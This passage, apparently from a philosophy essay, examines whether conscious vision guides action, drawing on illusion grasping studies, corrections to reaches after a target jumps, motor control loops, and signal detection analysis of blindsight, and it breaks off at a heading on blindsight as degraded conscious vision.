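A demonstrative is a word such as "this" or "thus", whose reference depends on the situation in which someone uses it. Suppose one person wants to tell another the angle of a slot. She could say that it is horizontal, or she could make a posting movement with her hand and say that the slot is to be acted on "thus", and her gesture would determine which angle she means. Mole calls a concept that picks out a property through a gesture in this way an embodied demonstrative, and he argues that such concepts can contribute to the content of visual experience.

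He first applies the idea to DF. The slot does not look vertical or tilted to her, or parallel to any other line. But he suggests that when she is about to post a card, she sees the slot as something to be acted on in this way. This experience guides her hand, so her action is not a zombie action.

On Mole's account, someone looking at the illusion sees the disc as "about so big", with the size determined by the gap she would hold up to show it. She also sees it as "reachable thus", with the size determined by her grasp. The two sizes differ, but she may not notice because her experience presents them in different ways. Similarly, a person might believe that a friend is 183 cm tall and also that he is five foot eight, about 10 cm shorter, and not notice the conflict until she converts one figure into the other.

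Wu had argued that the experiment in the dark rules out this explanation. The light went out as the hand left the button, so the visual states that set the grip were in place before the fingers took any shape. If a gesture has to happen before it can give someone a way of experiencing a size, this one came too late to affect those states.

Mole answers that the gesture need not happen first. A pianist who plays by ear can hear a chord as playable with a particular arrangement of the fingers before he plays it. Mole also suggests, more contentiously as he admits, that a listener may hear a speech sound as one to be uttered in a particular way without saying anything herself. So while the light was still on, a participant could already see the disc as reachable with a particular gesture.

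This seems a good answer to the objection about timing, but it does not show that people have such an experience. The pianist can also use what he hears to write down the notes, by playing the chord and looking at his fingers. Haffenden and Goodale's participants do not seem to have been able to do anything comparable. They knew that they would soon pick up the disc, and they estimated its size with the same finger and thumb, but their estimates still followed the illusion. Mole can reply that this kind of content is useful only for reaching, as he suggests in DF's case. That reply is consistent, but it removes the most obvious way to test whether the content is part of experience.

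Wu has another reason for the eighth step. He assumes that someone whose experience had contradictory content could notice it by attending in the right way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, and one version adds marks that show the lines are equal. Someone who attends to that whole figure can perhaps see the lines as equal and unequal at once. Wu thinks no amount of attention produces this effect with the Ebbinghaus discs. But if people can miss such contradictions even when they attend carefully, a participant's failure to notice two sizes is much weaker evidence that she experiences only one.

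The two philosophers also disagree about what would follow if the embodied experience were conscious but not visual. Wu thinks such an experience would not count against his thesis, which is about visual states. Mole thinks anyone who defends zombie action must show that no conscious awareness of any kind controls the movement. Otherwise the dispute depends on which experiences one decides to call "visual".

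### Comparing grips with estimates

The argument so far has assumed that the grip resists the illusion, but Pavani and colleagues (1999) and Franz and colleagues (2000) reported that the illusion affected the grip about as much as it affected perception. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues, in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain* (2016), compared six studies that used the traditional display and found that the studies' grip results were more consistent than their conclusions. The effects ranged from 0.95 to 1.6 mm. Pavani and colleagues found an effect of 0.95 mm and concluded that the illusion influences grasping, while Haffenden and Goodale found an effect of 1.0 mm and concluded that grasping largely escapes it.

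The measured effects on perception varied much more, partly because the studies used different tasks. Participants in the 1995 experiment compared two discs with each other but picked up only one. According to Kopiske and colleagues, a direct comparison gives an effect about 50% larger than the sum of the effects from comparing each disc separately with a neutral disc. Dividing the 2.5 mm effect on perception by 1.5 gives about 1.7 mm, close to the 1.6 mm effect on the grip. This rough calculation suggests that much of the original difference between the effects on perception and grip came from how the experiment measured perception.

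In *10 Years of Illusions* (2006), Smeets and Brenner identified four steps in the argument that the 1995 experiment shows action is immune to illusions, and they judged three of the steps doubtful. In their own model, grasping depends mainly on where the finger and thumb will touch the object rather than on its size. If the model is right, the state controlling the grasp might not represent the disc's size at all, and the first premise of Wu's argument would have to be about positions instead.

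### Correcting for response slope

Another problem is that finger-and-thumb estimates exaggerate real differences in size. In Haffenden and Goodale's experiment, estimates grew by about 1.6 mm for each extra millimetre of disc width. This rate of change is called the slope of the response. With a slope of 1.6, an illusion that makes a disc look 1 mm wider should add about 1.6 mm to the estimate. The grip has a shallower slope, so the same illusion should add less to it.

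Franz and colleagues therefore argue that one should divide each effect by the slope of the response:

corrected effect = measured effect ÷ slope

In an invented example, an experimenter varies the real width of a disc without changing the circles around it. For each extra millimetre, people open their grip 0.8 mm wider and their estimates increase by 1.6 mm. The experimenter then keeps the disc the same and changes the circles. The grip changes by 0.8 mm and the estimates by 1.6 mm.

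| Response | Measured illusion effect | Slope | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip | 0.8 mm | 0.8 | 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1.0 mm |
| Estimate | 1.6 mm | 1.6 | 1.6 ÷ 1.6 = 1.0 mm |

The illusion seemed to affect the estimates twice as much as the grip. But in both tasks, people responded as they would have to a real change of 1 mm, so the apparent dissociation disappears. (To compare discs of different sizes, researchers often express the corrected effect as a percentage of the disc's width. If the disc in this example were 30 mm wide, the effect would be about 3.3%.)

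The correction assumes that an illusory difference in size affects the response in the same way as a real one. Goodale and David Westwood are sceptical of it, but its defenders have a good argument. Without the correction, two tasks can give different results even when nobody disputes that both measure perception.

But it cannot explain everything Haffenden and Goodale found. On the trials where discs of different sizes looked equal, people's estimates for the two were almost the same, and dividing that difference by 1.6 still leaves almost zero. Yet their grip differed by 2.11 mm. If the same visual information about size had controlled both responses, their grip should have been about equal too. Someone had to repeat this test with more people to settle the matter.

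### The study in four laboratories

Kopiske and colleagues did so in Parma, Aberdeen, Erlangen and Hamburg, with 36 people in each laboratory. A journal had accepted their plan before they collected any data. Participants saw one disc at a time, and their glasses blocked their view once the finger or thumb had moved 20 mm. They grasped the discs and also judged their size in three ways: by choosing a matching circle from a printed series, by showing the size with finger and thumb while they could see their hand, and by doing the same without seeing it.

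The study also tested Haffenden and Goodale's explanation for the small effects on the grip. In the traditional display, the small circles lie too close to the disc for fingers to fit between, while the large circles lie about a finger's width away. If the motor system treats the circles as obstacles, people may open their hand around the whole ring of small circles but fit their fingers inside the ring of large ones. Their grip would then be wider among the small circles, but not because of how large the disc looks. Goodale reports that the effect on the grip disappeared when his group made the gaps equal, but Franz and colleagues had found the opposite in 2003.

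Kopiske and colleagues separated the two explanations by also using small circles far from the disc and large circles near it. If people were avoiding obstacles, they should open their hand wider when the large circles were near. They opened it wider when the small circles were far away, to an average of 68.5 mm, compared with 68.0 mm when the large circles were near. The difference was tiny but statistically reliable, and it was in the direction of the illusion. With the traditional arrangement, the difference was about 1.15 mm.

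The slopes differed between the tasks much as earlier work had suggested:

| Task | Slope |
|---|---|
| Grasping without sight of the hand | 0.92 |
| Choosing a matching circle | 1.19 |
| Estimating with sight of the hand | 1.41 |
| Estimating without sight of the hand | 1.60 |

Without the correction, the illusion affected the finger-and-thumb estimates significantly more than the grip. But in all but one of the comparisons, it also affected those estimates more than people's choice of a matching circle, although both tasks measure how large the disc looks. After the correction, almost all of these differences disappeared, and the illusion affected the grip about as much as it affected perception.

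The test with discs that looked equal gave a clearer result, because it hardly depends on the correction. For each person, Kopiske and colleagues changed the size of the discs in steps of 0.25 mm to find a pair that looked equal. The disc among large circles was on average 3.9% wider than the one among small circles. If the grip followed true size, it should have differed by a corresponding amount, but it differed by only about 1%, which was not significantly different from zero. In the matching task, people also judged the larger disc to be about 1% wider, so the discs had not looked exactly equal, and the grip reflected the small difference that people still saw.

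The study also tested whether people who saw a stronger illusion showed a larger effect on their grip. Five of the nine correlations between grasping and the perceptual tasks were significant, but none was larger than 0.30. Grip measurements vary so much from trial to trial that one could not expect strong correlations even if the same visual information controlled both grip and perceptual judgments. These results only modestly support the idea that it does.

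Whitwell and Goodale criticised the study's methods and said it added nothing new. Kopiske and colleagues rejected both charges in *Do visual illusions affect grasping?* (2017) and argued that the two sides now agreed in practice on several facts. A reviewer had also questioned whether showing one disc at a time was a fair test, since the original experiments had shown two. Kopiske and colleagues replied that with two discs, people compare both when they judge but grasp only one. They added that defenders of the two-stream theory had also used single displays.

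Their answer justifies the design, but it doesn't fully explain why Haffenden and Goodale found such a large difference in grip between discs that looked equal. That experiment had far fewer participants, and a display with two discs may also have changed how people prepared their grasp. Until someone explains the difference, the larger and better controlled study deserves more weight. That leaves Wu without good support for his first premise in this case, because in the larger study the grip changed between the rings, and its changes matched those in the disc's apparent size.

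### Does experience cause the effect on the grip?

Even if the illusion affects the grip as well as the report, the experience of the disc may not guide the hand. Kozuch points out that an illusion may arise in early visual areas that send information to both visual streams. The unconscious dorsal stream could then receive the error from those areas without any input from conscious vision, and the grip would match the report because both had a common source.

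Kozuch also denies that a partial effect on the grip would count as guidance. Suppose an illusion makes a disc look 2 mm wider, but the hand prepares for a disc only 1 mm wider. Visual experience might have influenced the hand, but the size controlling the grasp would not be the size the person sees. Kozuch says experience has then only "modulated" the action. Briscoe and Schwenkler, by contrast, think partial effects show that conscious vision contributes to motor programming alongside other visual information.

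They add that an action resists illusions only when it is quick and well practised, and the person uses both eyes and her right hand. Gonzalez and colleagues found, for example, that the Ebbinghaus and Ponzo illusions affected grasps with the left hand but not with the right, whichever hand people preferred. Kozuch objects that this study did not measure how large the objects looked, so it cannot show that the illusions affected the left hand as much as they affected experience. He also thinks that differences between the brain's hemispheres might explain the result without any greater contribution from consciousness.

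### Evidence from other illusions

The debate also draws on illusions other than the Ebbinghaus. In the Ponzo illusion, two lines converge like railway tracks, and an object near the narrow end looks larger than an equal object near the wide end. Ganel, Tanzer and Goodale (2008) chose pairs in which the larger object looked smaller. People still opened their hand wider for the object that was really larger.

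Slope correction cannot remove a result like this, because dividing by a positive slope changes the size of an effect but not its direction, and here the grip and the reports went in opposite directions. Kopiske and colleagues warn that such an experiment does not measure how strongly the illusion affects the grip, and that the tasks might have differed in other ways. Still, if those differences do not explain the result, the grip must have depended at least partly on visual information about size other than the object's apparent size.

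Another example is a hollow mask lit from below, whose inside looks like an ordinary face bulging outwards. Króliczak and colleagues fixed small magnets to such a mask and asked people to flick them off as quickly and accurately as they could. People did this easily, even though the magnets appeared to be somewhere else. But the illusion strongly affected them when they pointed slowly to where they saw a magnet.

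Briscoe and Schwenkler take the slow pointing as evidence that conscious vision controls slower actions. Kozuch replies that the experimenters used the pointing to find out where the magnets appeared to be. His reply seems right, because they had asked people to point to where they perceived the target. The pointing was therefore a report, and the illusion was bound to affect it. On this reading, the contrast between the pointing and the accurate flicking is a dissociation between a report and an action.

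Whitwell and colleagues (2018) tried to address the known problems together, using the Sander illusion. In its usual version, two diagonals inside a parallelogram are the same length, but one looks much longer. Kozuch explains that because the figure is asymmetrical, the experimenters could turn it between trials and so separate the illusion's effect from any effect of avoiding obstacles. Goggles blocked the participants' view as soon as they began to reach. The illusion still affected action and perception differently, and Kozuch considers this case particularly convincing.

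These experiments are a better basis for Wu's argument than the Ebbinghaus discs. He needs a case in which the size guiding the hand differs from the size the person reports, but the grip need not be accurate or even resist the illusion completely. The result with the Ponzo illusion comes close to providing such a case, and Wu says his argument can be adapted to cases like it. But the argument would still need the premise that the object does not look two sizes at once, and neither grips nor estimates can show whether Mole is right that people may experience a second size without noticing it.

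## Corrections to a reach that go unnoticed, and how much of ordinary action they cover

In the illusion experiments, the hand and the report differ by a millimetre or two, which is hard to interpret. The contrast is simpler when a target moves while someone is reaching for it. The person's hand goes to the new position, but they deny that the target moved.

### Moving a target during an eye movement

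When something appears off to one side and a person wants to touch it, her eyes jump towards it after about 200 milliseconds, in a rapid movement called a saccade. Her hand sets off 50 to 100 milliseconds later. During the saccade the image sweeps across her retina and her brain partly suppresses the resulting signals, so she is bad at noticing anything that moves just then. In 1979 Bruce Bridgeman and colleagues shifted a target slightly as the saccade began. Participants could not report the shift, but they could still point to the target's new position.

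In *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping*, Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues (2013) review later experiments and explain that ordinary errors in eye movements also help to hide the shift. The first saccade usually falls about 10% short, a second one brings the gaze onto the target, and people do not notice an error of 10 to 20%. If a target is 30 cm away, for example, the eyes first land at about 27 cm, 3 cm short. If the target has meanwhile moved to 33 cm, they land 6 cm short, and the person cannot tell this from a poor saccade.

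Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc used this method in 1986, moving the target slightly nearer or further away. Participants could not see their hand once it had started to move. None of them reported a jump, but their hand landed nearer or further away by the same amount as the target had moved. The reach took about as long as usual, and the hand sped up and slowed down only once, so participants had not finished one movement and then added another.

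In 1992 Prablanc and Olivier Martin moved the target sideways, so the hand had to change direction. Again nobody detected a jump. The hand began to turn about 142 to 167 milliseconds after the jump, whether or not participants could see their hand, and the correction removed about 90% of the error. It added 65 to 80 milliseconds to a movement that normally took 420. A later study found that people make most of the correction on the first trial, so they do not learn it in the laboratory.

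Participants denied only that the target had moved. After the second saccade they were looking straight at it, and presumably they saw it where it was. Someone can see where a thing is without noticing that it has just moved, and correcting the reach requires only its present position. The report and the movement therefore concern different properties. Because the dissociation argument requires them to concern the same one, these results do not show, as they seem to, that an unconscious visual state guided the hand to the target's new position. To show that, one would need evidence that the correction began before the person had any experience of the target in its new place.

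### Correcting before reporting

Castiello and colleagues (1991), in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, tried to measure when people become aware that a target has changed. Participants reached for whichever of three upright rods was lit. Sometimes the light switched to another rod as their hand began to move. They then had to redirect their hand, and also to say "Tah!" as soon as they became aware of the change.

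On trials with a change, the hand's acceleration peaked after 107 milliseconds, compared with 120 on normal trials, so the correction had begun by then. Participants said "Tah!" 420 milliseconds after the change, more than 300 milliseconds after the correction began. According to Briscoe and Schwenkler, some were surprised that they were already lifting the second rod as they spoke. The two tasks did not seem to interfere with each other, since people corrected just as quickly when they did not have to speak and spoke just as quickly when they did not have to reach.

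Some of the 420 milliseconds must have gone into producing the sound, so the experience began earlier than the report, though the experiment cannot show how much earlier. But if the experience caused the correction, it must have arisen within about 100 milliseconds, and participants must then have taken another 300 to utter a syllable they had already prepared.

A companion study, *Measuring time to awareness* (1991), makes it less likely that a single experience triggers both the correction and the report. In it, the object seemed to grow suddenly as the hand set off, and the report came only 150 milliseconds after the correction. When the object changed position instead, the interval was about twice as long. If a single experience triggered both responses, we would expect the two intervals to be roughly equal. This is not conclusive, because corrections for position and size may take different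 times to carry out, but it fits better with Castiello and colleagues' view that the correction and the report arise independently.

Gaveau and colleagues also mention experiments in which a second image follows the first so closely that people cannot consciously see the first. The hand still corrects towards the first image. These cases avoid the problem about position, provided that the participants really did not see that image.

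### Correcting against instructions

In the experiments so far, participants wanted to reach the target wherever it was. Pisella, Gréa and colleagues (2000), in *An 'automatic pilot' for the hand in human posterior parietal cortex*, asked whether people could prevent the correction. Participants pointed quickly at a green dot on a touch screen. On 20% of trials, the dot jumped 3.5 degrees to one side as the finger left the screen. Some participants had to follow it, and others had to stop moving at once. For two further groups, a green and a red dot were present from the start and swapped colours, so the target changed places without either dot moving. Each group had six people.

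| Change | Told to correct | Told to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dot jumped | Corrected without a significant increase in movement time | Touched the new position on 9% of these trials |
| Dots swapped colours | Corrected, but took significantly longer | No reliable corrections |

The people who followed the jumping dot against instructions knew they had made a mistake and were very frustrated. Almost all of these errors happened in movements that lasted between 200 and 300 milliseconds. In movements of 200 to 240 milliseconds, people corrected equally often whichever instruction they had received. The instruction made a difference only in longer movements, and beyond about 300 milliseconds people could always obey it.

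Brian Day and Ian Lyon found something similar when they asked people to point to the side opposite the one a target moved to. The hand first went the wrong way, towards the target, and turned back only after about 200 milliseconds. When people had to follow the target, their hand responded after about 125 milliseconds.

Participants in these experiments could see the target jump, and Pisella and colleagues used the jump as the signal to stop. The corrections therefore show that a person can make a movement without intending to, but not that the visual state guiding it is unconscious. A motorist, for example, may be unable to avoid looking at a crash and still see it consciously.

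A patient, IG, who had optic ataxia after a stroke damaged the back of both her parietal lobes, showed the reverse pattern. She could describe every jump, and she stopped her hand as quickly as healthy people did. But when she had to follow the dot, she made very few fast corrections and many slow ones, and when she had to stop, she never touched the new position by mistake. She said stopping was easier because to change direction she first had to work out which way the dot had gone. So seeing the jump is not enough for a fast correction, although IG could use what she saw to make a slow one.

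### A false view of the hand

Experimenters can also leave the target alone and change what people see of their own movement. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, asked people to draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed a line from a computer screen. On some trials this line matched the one they were drawing, and on others the computer made it deviate. People steered their hand off course to keep the visible line straight, and were unaware of where their hand had gone. Gaveau and colleagues take this work to show that people judge where their hand is mainly by what they see and much less by what they feel.

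People miss some changes to what they see of their movements, but they notice larger ones. In *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, participants performed a tracking task while the experimenters rotated the visual display. They could not tell a rotation of 20 degrees from none, although it changed the path of their hand and increased their errors. They did notice a rotation of 60 degrees. In a study with a smaller change, Jeffrey Saunders and David Knill showed people a dot in place of their fingertip and shifted it by 2 cm as the hand began to move. Nobody noticed the shift, but the hand began to correct for it after about 160 milliseconds.

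Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants could see the line they were correcting. Perhaps they consciously saw it begin to lean and straightened it, without realising that their hand had changed course. They were wrong about their own movement, so the experiment is better evidence that people know little about how they carry out an action than that the vision guiding the action is unconscious.

### How the hand corrects itself

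Many scientists who study movement explain such corrections with a control loop. Shepherd (2015) describes the general model in *Conscious Control over Action*:

1. The loop starts from a goal, for example to have the fingertip on the dot.
2. A controller, or inverse model, calculates a motor command that should achieve the goal.
3. The command goes to the muscles, and a copy goes to a predictor, or forward model. The predictor calculates what feedback the movement should produce.
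4. One comparison sets the goal against this prediction, and another sets it against the feedback that actually arrives from the senses. If either comparison finds an error, the controller changes the command.
5. A third comparison sets the prediction against the actual feedback. An error here improves the predictor for future movements.

When a target jumps during a saccade, the eyes land and provide a better estimate of its position, which updates the goal of the reach. The predicted end of the movement no longer matches the goal, so the controller adjusts the command. Because the prediction is available before the hand arrives, the adjustment can start early and blend into the movement. The model also explains why Prablanc and Martin's participants did about as well without seeing their hand. The loop can estimate the hand's position from the copy of the command and sensations in the arm.

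The same process seems to operate when the target stays still. In another experiment from 1986, Prablanc, Pélisson and Goodale had people point at stationary targets without seeing their hand. People were more accurate if the target stayed lit after the saccade than if it went out as the saccade began, so they must have used the later view to improve a reach they had already planned. They were less accurate when they had to look at the target before starting to point. A jumping target therefore enlarges an error that the eyes make anyway and the hand normally corrects.

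The correction can, however, be partial or absent. When a target jumped as the hand set off, people corrected for 88 to 100% of the change, but when it jumped at the hand's top speed they corrected for only 20 to 40%. In very fast reaches, lasting about 210 milliseconds, they did not correct for an unnoticed jump. After a large change of direction, the hand speeds up a second time and the movement takes longer, which suggests the person has added a new command.

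The model does not require any of its stages to be conscious or unconscious. It shows how a person could correct a reach without experiencing the error, but it would also fit a person who experienced every step.

### Executive and implementational control

Picking up a cup involves many such loops, which control the direction of the arm, the opening of the fingers, the firmness of the grip and the tilt of the cup. They form a hierarchy in which small goals serve larger ones. Within it, Shepherd distinguishes executive control, which consists of making, detailing, monitoring and revising a plan, from implementational control, which turns a fairly definite goal into movement. In his example, Peter Pan is fighting Captain Hook and plans to bait him into exposing his left side. Peter's lunges and changes of grip are implementational. If he is wounded and decides to escape instead, that decision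 is executive.

The distinction is a matter of degree, but damage can affect the two aspects separately. People with ideomotor apraxia struggle to perform basic movements, while people with ideational apraxia struggle with the ideas behind an action, such as what a tool is for.

Participants in the jumping-target experiments could say what they were trying to do and which target they were aiming at, but they didn't notice an adjustment in how they did it. Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants likewise knew that they were drawing a straight line. Both groups could report the executive part of the action but not a piece of its implementation. In Pisella and colleagues' experiment, which also timed the executive part, a decision to stop began to affect the hand only in movements lasting at least 240 milliseconds, and by then the correction loop had often redirected it.

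Shepherd doubts that this should surprise anyone. He thinks a "zombie challenge" is interesting only if it contradicts how acting feels, or what we believe about how it feels, and few people feel that vision is adjusting their grip by millimetres. In his other article, he points out that someone can experience herself trying to move her arm without experiencing every small movement it makes. Clark answers that unconscious vision also sets the general direction of the arm and the way it moves. That would be surprising, but the experiments in this section do not establish it, because they concern changes to a movement already under way.

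Shepherd also objects to Clark's sharp division between selecting an action and controlling it. Planning continues after the hand starts moving, because intentions are often incomplete and circumstances change. IG's slow corrections are a small example, since she saw where the dot had gone, worked out what to do and redirected her hand during a single reach.

### From corrections to the Strong Thesis

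The unnoticed jumps, together with Castiello and colleagues' timings, give good, though not decisive, support to Wu's Minimal Thesis. The Strong Thesis requires that most of the visual states that directly control everyday actions be unconscious. This is very probably true if every adjustment in every loop counts as a separate state, since people make many small corrections and can report hardly any of them. But that count gives a tiny change in wrist angle the same weight as the width that sets the whole grasp.

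Shepherd's own measure avoids this difficulty. He counts control as conscious when a conscious state makes a critical contribution, which roughly means that the person's action would match her intention less well without it. A surgeon could operate badly without conscious vision even if most of the states guiding her hand are unconscious.

It is also risky to infer how people program a movement from how they correct it. Pisella and colleagues think that the posterior parietal cortex is essential for fast corrections because other visual areas are too slow to take part. They do not extend this claim to programming, which happens before the movement, when there is more time. They allow that programming may involve other areas and that the ventral stream can influence it.

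Briscoe and Schwenkler accept the evidence from unnoticed jumps. They compare the corrections people make to a motorist's swerve before she consciously sees the animal in the road. Their Control Thesis is mainly about actions that need closer attention, such as a surgeon's first attempt at a new technique. They also use a list by Donald Norman and Tim Shallice, which includes troubleshooting, dangerous actions and actions that require overcoming a strong habit.

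Delayed actions provide some of the best evidence that the ventral stream contributes to action in healthy people. Milner describes an experiment in which researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt brain areas while healthy people grasped objects. Disrupting a dorsal area involved in grasping impaired both immediate and delayed grasps, while disrupting the lateral occipital area, the ventral area that DF has lost, impaired only delayed ones. In a separate scanning study, this ventral area became active again when people reached after a delay, even though they were in complete darkness.

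The result supports Briscoe and Schwenkler on delayed grasps, but it suggests that people can grasp a visible object immediately without much help from this ventral area. Since the dorsal area mattered in both cases, the ventral information may have reached the hand through it. The ventral guidance would then be indirect by Kozuch's criterion.

Shepherd offers as evidence an experiment in which people hit a ball towards the end of a line in the Müller-Lyer illusion. The experimenters sometimes flipped the arrowheads after the swing had begun, and the speed of the hit changed in the direction of the new illusion. If an illusory change can affect a movement this late, perhaps conscious vision helps with sudden corrections too. But an illusion that arises early in visual processing could affect the movement and the conscious experience separately, as Kozuch says of other illusions.

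Shepherd also cites a study in which experienced golfers putted from five feet until they missed, holing about 23 putts on average first. During the stroke, they kept their eyes fixed for more than 800 milliseconds on successful putts, but for only 560 on the miss. After hitting the ball, they held their gaze for 400 milliseconds on successful putts and for less than 100 on the miss. The time they spent looking while preparing did not differ significantly. Shepherd suggests that consciously keeping one's attention on the ball may help to control the stroke. The study supports this only weakly, because the golfers' gaze after they hit the ball could not have guided the putt. A steady gaze may just be a sign of a steady stroke, and people may also direct their attention unconsciously.

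Schenk and McIntosh argue from broader evidence, including brain damage and illusions, that visual experience plays a larger role in action than Milner and Goodale allow. Their view and the Control Thesis both conflict with the claim that nobody can ever experience the visual information that programs a movement. Neither has to conflict with the Strong Thesis, because visual experience could guide action sometimes but not usually. People spend much of the day handling familiar things right in front of them, and those actions may not need guidance from visual experience.

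### Kozuch's argument from anatomy

In his earlier article, Kozuch proposes an argument that is meant to work even if people have visual experiences they fail to report:

1. If conscious vision directly guides movement, some visual area must produce representations that are conscious and also feed straight into motor control.
2. The areas that produce conscious visual representations are distinct from the areas that feed straight into motor control.
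3. So conscious vision does not directly guide movement.

If this argument works, it does not matter whether DF has an unreported experience of a block's width, because the experience would be in the wrong place to guide her hand.

Anatomy gives the second premise some support. Milner describes direct pathways from the dorsal stream to structures that control the muscles of the eyes and limbs. The ventral stream has few such pathways or none, and connects instead with areas involved in memory, emotion and social behaviour.

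The claim about consciousness is harder to defend. Jesse Prinz, Vittorio Gallese and others think that some dorsal representations are conscious. To test this, researchers have to compare activity or damage in a brain area with what people can report, which would miss any experience that people cannot report. Kozuch therefore avoids the problem of unreported experience less fully than he hopes, because his argument only moves it from the individual experiment to the evidence for the map of the brain.

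The newer "direct dorsal control account" raises a further problem for the argument. *A fresh look at the two visual streams* (2021) proposes it as a replacement for Milner and Goodale's theory, arguing that the streams are not isolated and that both now seem to be involved in conscious experience and in controlling ongoing movements. The article claims that the new account avoids three empirical objections to the old one and has similarly significant implications for the mind. But if the dorsal stream contributes to experience, showing that it directly controls a movement does not show that the controlling state is unconscious. A defender of zombie action would need to identify which dorsal states are unconscious.

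### How often does conscious vision guide movement?

Even if the anatomical argument succeeds, conscious vision could still guide movement often but indirectly. Kozuch argues that it rarely does, citing studies of illusions and of ventral damage in which the content that guides the hand seems to be missing from experience. He thinks it would be strange if people acted on unconscious vision in all these cases but switched to conscious vision whenever the brain was healthy and there was no illusion. He does not rely on optic ataxia here, because damage to the dorsal stream might cut the route by which conscious information normally reaches the hand. The same reasoning applies to IG's missing corrections.

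The inference from ventral damage has a similar weakness. DF's case shows how much the dorsal stream can do when the ventral stream sends it no information about shape, but not whether it normally receives such information. Milner thinks that signals from the ventral stream to the dorsal stream are crucial for complex and flexible movements, so it would not be surprising if healthy people used a source of information that DF has lost. The illusion studies are better evidence on this point because they involve healthy people, but their results are mixed.

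The magnetic stimulation results seem more useful than either, since they come from healthy people grasping ordinary objects. If disrupting a ventral area involved in seeing shape does not impair immediate grasps, then people probably do not need conscious vision of shape for them. That makes the Strong Thesis plausible for quick, simple grasps of things in view, which are a large part of everyday handling. The results leave open how people thread needles, carry full cups across a room or use a tool for the first time. Nobody in this debate has measured how much of an ordinary day such actions take up, or how often conscious vision contributes to simple grasps without being necessary.

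## Blindsight: what a denial of seeing shows

DF at least sees the block whose width she cannot report, but some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field. They can still reach for things there or guess correctly what they are. Lawrence Weiskrantz called this blindsight. Most researchers take it to be vision without awareness, which would make actions based on it good candidates for zombie actions. That conclusion depends on what a patient's denial shows. She may deny seeing because what she sees is too faint or strange to count as seeing. Or her denial may be correct about one part of her visual system but be no evidence about the part that guides her hand.

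In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), Phillips reviews the experiments on GY, the best-studied patient. A traffic accident when GY was eight led to the loss of almost all the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere, which deals with the right side of the visual field. GY said he had lost all his vision on that side and as a boy used to walk into lamp-posts. When experimenters flashed bright spots there and asked him to press a button if he saw something, he hardly ever pressed it unless the spots were near the centre of his gaze. But in some conditions, when he had to say which way a stimulus was moving, he was right almost every time.

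### Acting on things in the blind field

A person making a forced guess about a direction of motion is still answering a question. Moving towards or around objects is closer to the kind of action that defenders of zombie action have in mind.

In 2008 de Gelder and colleagues described TN, who had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides and so had no intact half of the visual field to rely on. He walked down a corridor without help and avoided the obstacles in it. In 2018 Prentiss and colleagues reported a patient whose hand turned during a reach to match the orientation of an object the patient did not see.

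Anthony Marcel's work with GY and another patient, TP, most resembles DF's grasping. Brogaard (2011), in *Conscious Vision for Action Versus Unconscious Vision for Action?*, describes how Marcel placed cylinders and spheres, chosen because they call for different grasps, near the patients' hands. The patients opened their eyes when he told them to and immediately picked up the object, without trying to guess what it was. Their movements were remarkably accurate for the object's position, shape, size and orientation.

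These tasks require different information. To get around a chair, TN needed to know roughly where it was. The patient whose hand turned needed an orientation, and Marcel's patients needed something like a size and a shape.

Blindsight patients are much worse at judging shape. Weiskrantz's first patient, DB, could tell an X from an O in his blind field, but apparently by the orientation of the lines. When Weiskrantz matched the orientations, DB could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, or a square from a rectangle unless the rectangle was very long. This resembles DF's trouble with blocks, though DB and Marcel's patients had different injuries.

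Some apparent blindsight may have simpler explanations. Small islands of working cortex can survive inside the damaged area, and nobody has been able to map DB's damage carefully because he has metal clips in his brain. Light from a target can also scatter into the part of the field where the patient sees normally. Neither explanation easily accounts for GY's performance, because researchers have mapped his damage in detail and he succeeds at many different tasks.

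### The criterion problem

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can detect something from how willing she is to say she detects it. Suppose a faint light appears on half of the trials, and each time the person says "yes" or "no" to whether it appeared. Her visual system produces some evidence on every trial, and random noise makes the amount vary even when there is no light. She says "yes" only if the evidence passes a certain level, called her response criterion.

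Her hit rate, *H*, is how often she says "yes" when the light is there. Her false alarm rate, *F*, is how often she says "yes" when it is not. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and smaller proportions give negative values. The two measures are then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

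Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average evidence with the light and without it. The criterion, c, is 0 if she favours neither answer and positive if she leans towards "no".

A hypothetical patient says "yes" on 31% of the trials with a light and 7% of those without one. The corresponding *z* values are about −0.50 and −1.48, so her d' is −0.50 + 1.48 = 0.98 and her c is 1.98 ÷ 2 = 0.99. She says "no" on about four trials in five and misses most of the lights, so she would seem nearly blind to them.

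If the light appears in one of two intervals and she has to say which, she no longer needs a criterion, because she can pick the interval that gave her more evidence. Comparing two noisy amounts of evidence makes the noise √2 times larger, so her expected accuracy is about 76%, the proportion of the standard normal curve below 0.69 (0.98 ÷ √2).

The same sensitivity can go with very different reports:

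| Criterion | "Yes" with a light | "Yes" without a light | Correct in the two-interval test |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| c = 0.99 | 31% | 7% | 76% |
| c = 1.87 | 8% | 1% | 76% |

The last row uses a criterion that Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured in GY, who showed almost no bias in the two-interval test. A person with his criterion and this modest sensitivity would deny seeing a light nearly every time one appeared, even though she had the same evidence when she said "no" as when she chose an interval.

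The calculation assumes that the noise follows a normal curve, that it varies equally with and without the light, and that the person keeps her criterion steady. It also fails when someone never says "yes", because *z*(0) is minus infinity. Phillips (2020) discusses this problem for two of the eight patients studied in *Making sense of blindsense*. Neither made a false alarm, and they had one hit between them. Researchers can calculate d' by replacing the zeros with small numbers, but Phillips argues that the result is unreliable. The patients may have detected nothing or been extremely cautious.

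In their published debate, Phillips and Block call this general difficulty the "problem of the criterion". It means that a denial alone doesn't show whether the person had an experience. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* argues that many procedures set too strict a standard for counting perception as unconscious, and so could make unconscious perception look rarer than it is.

### Is blindsight degraded conscious vision?

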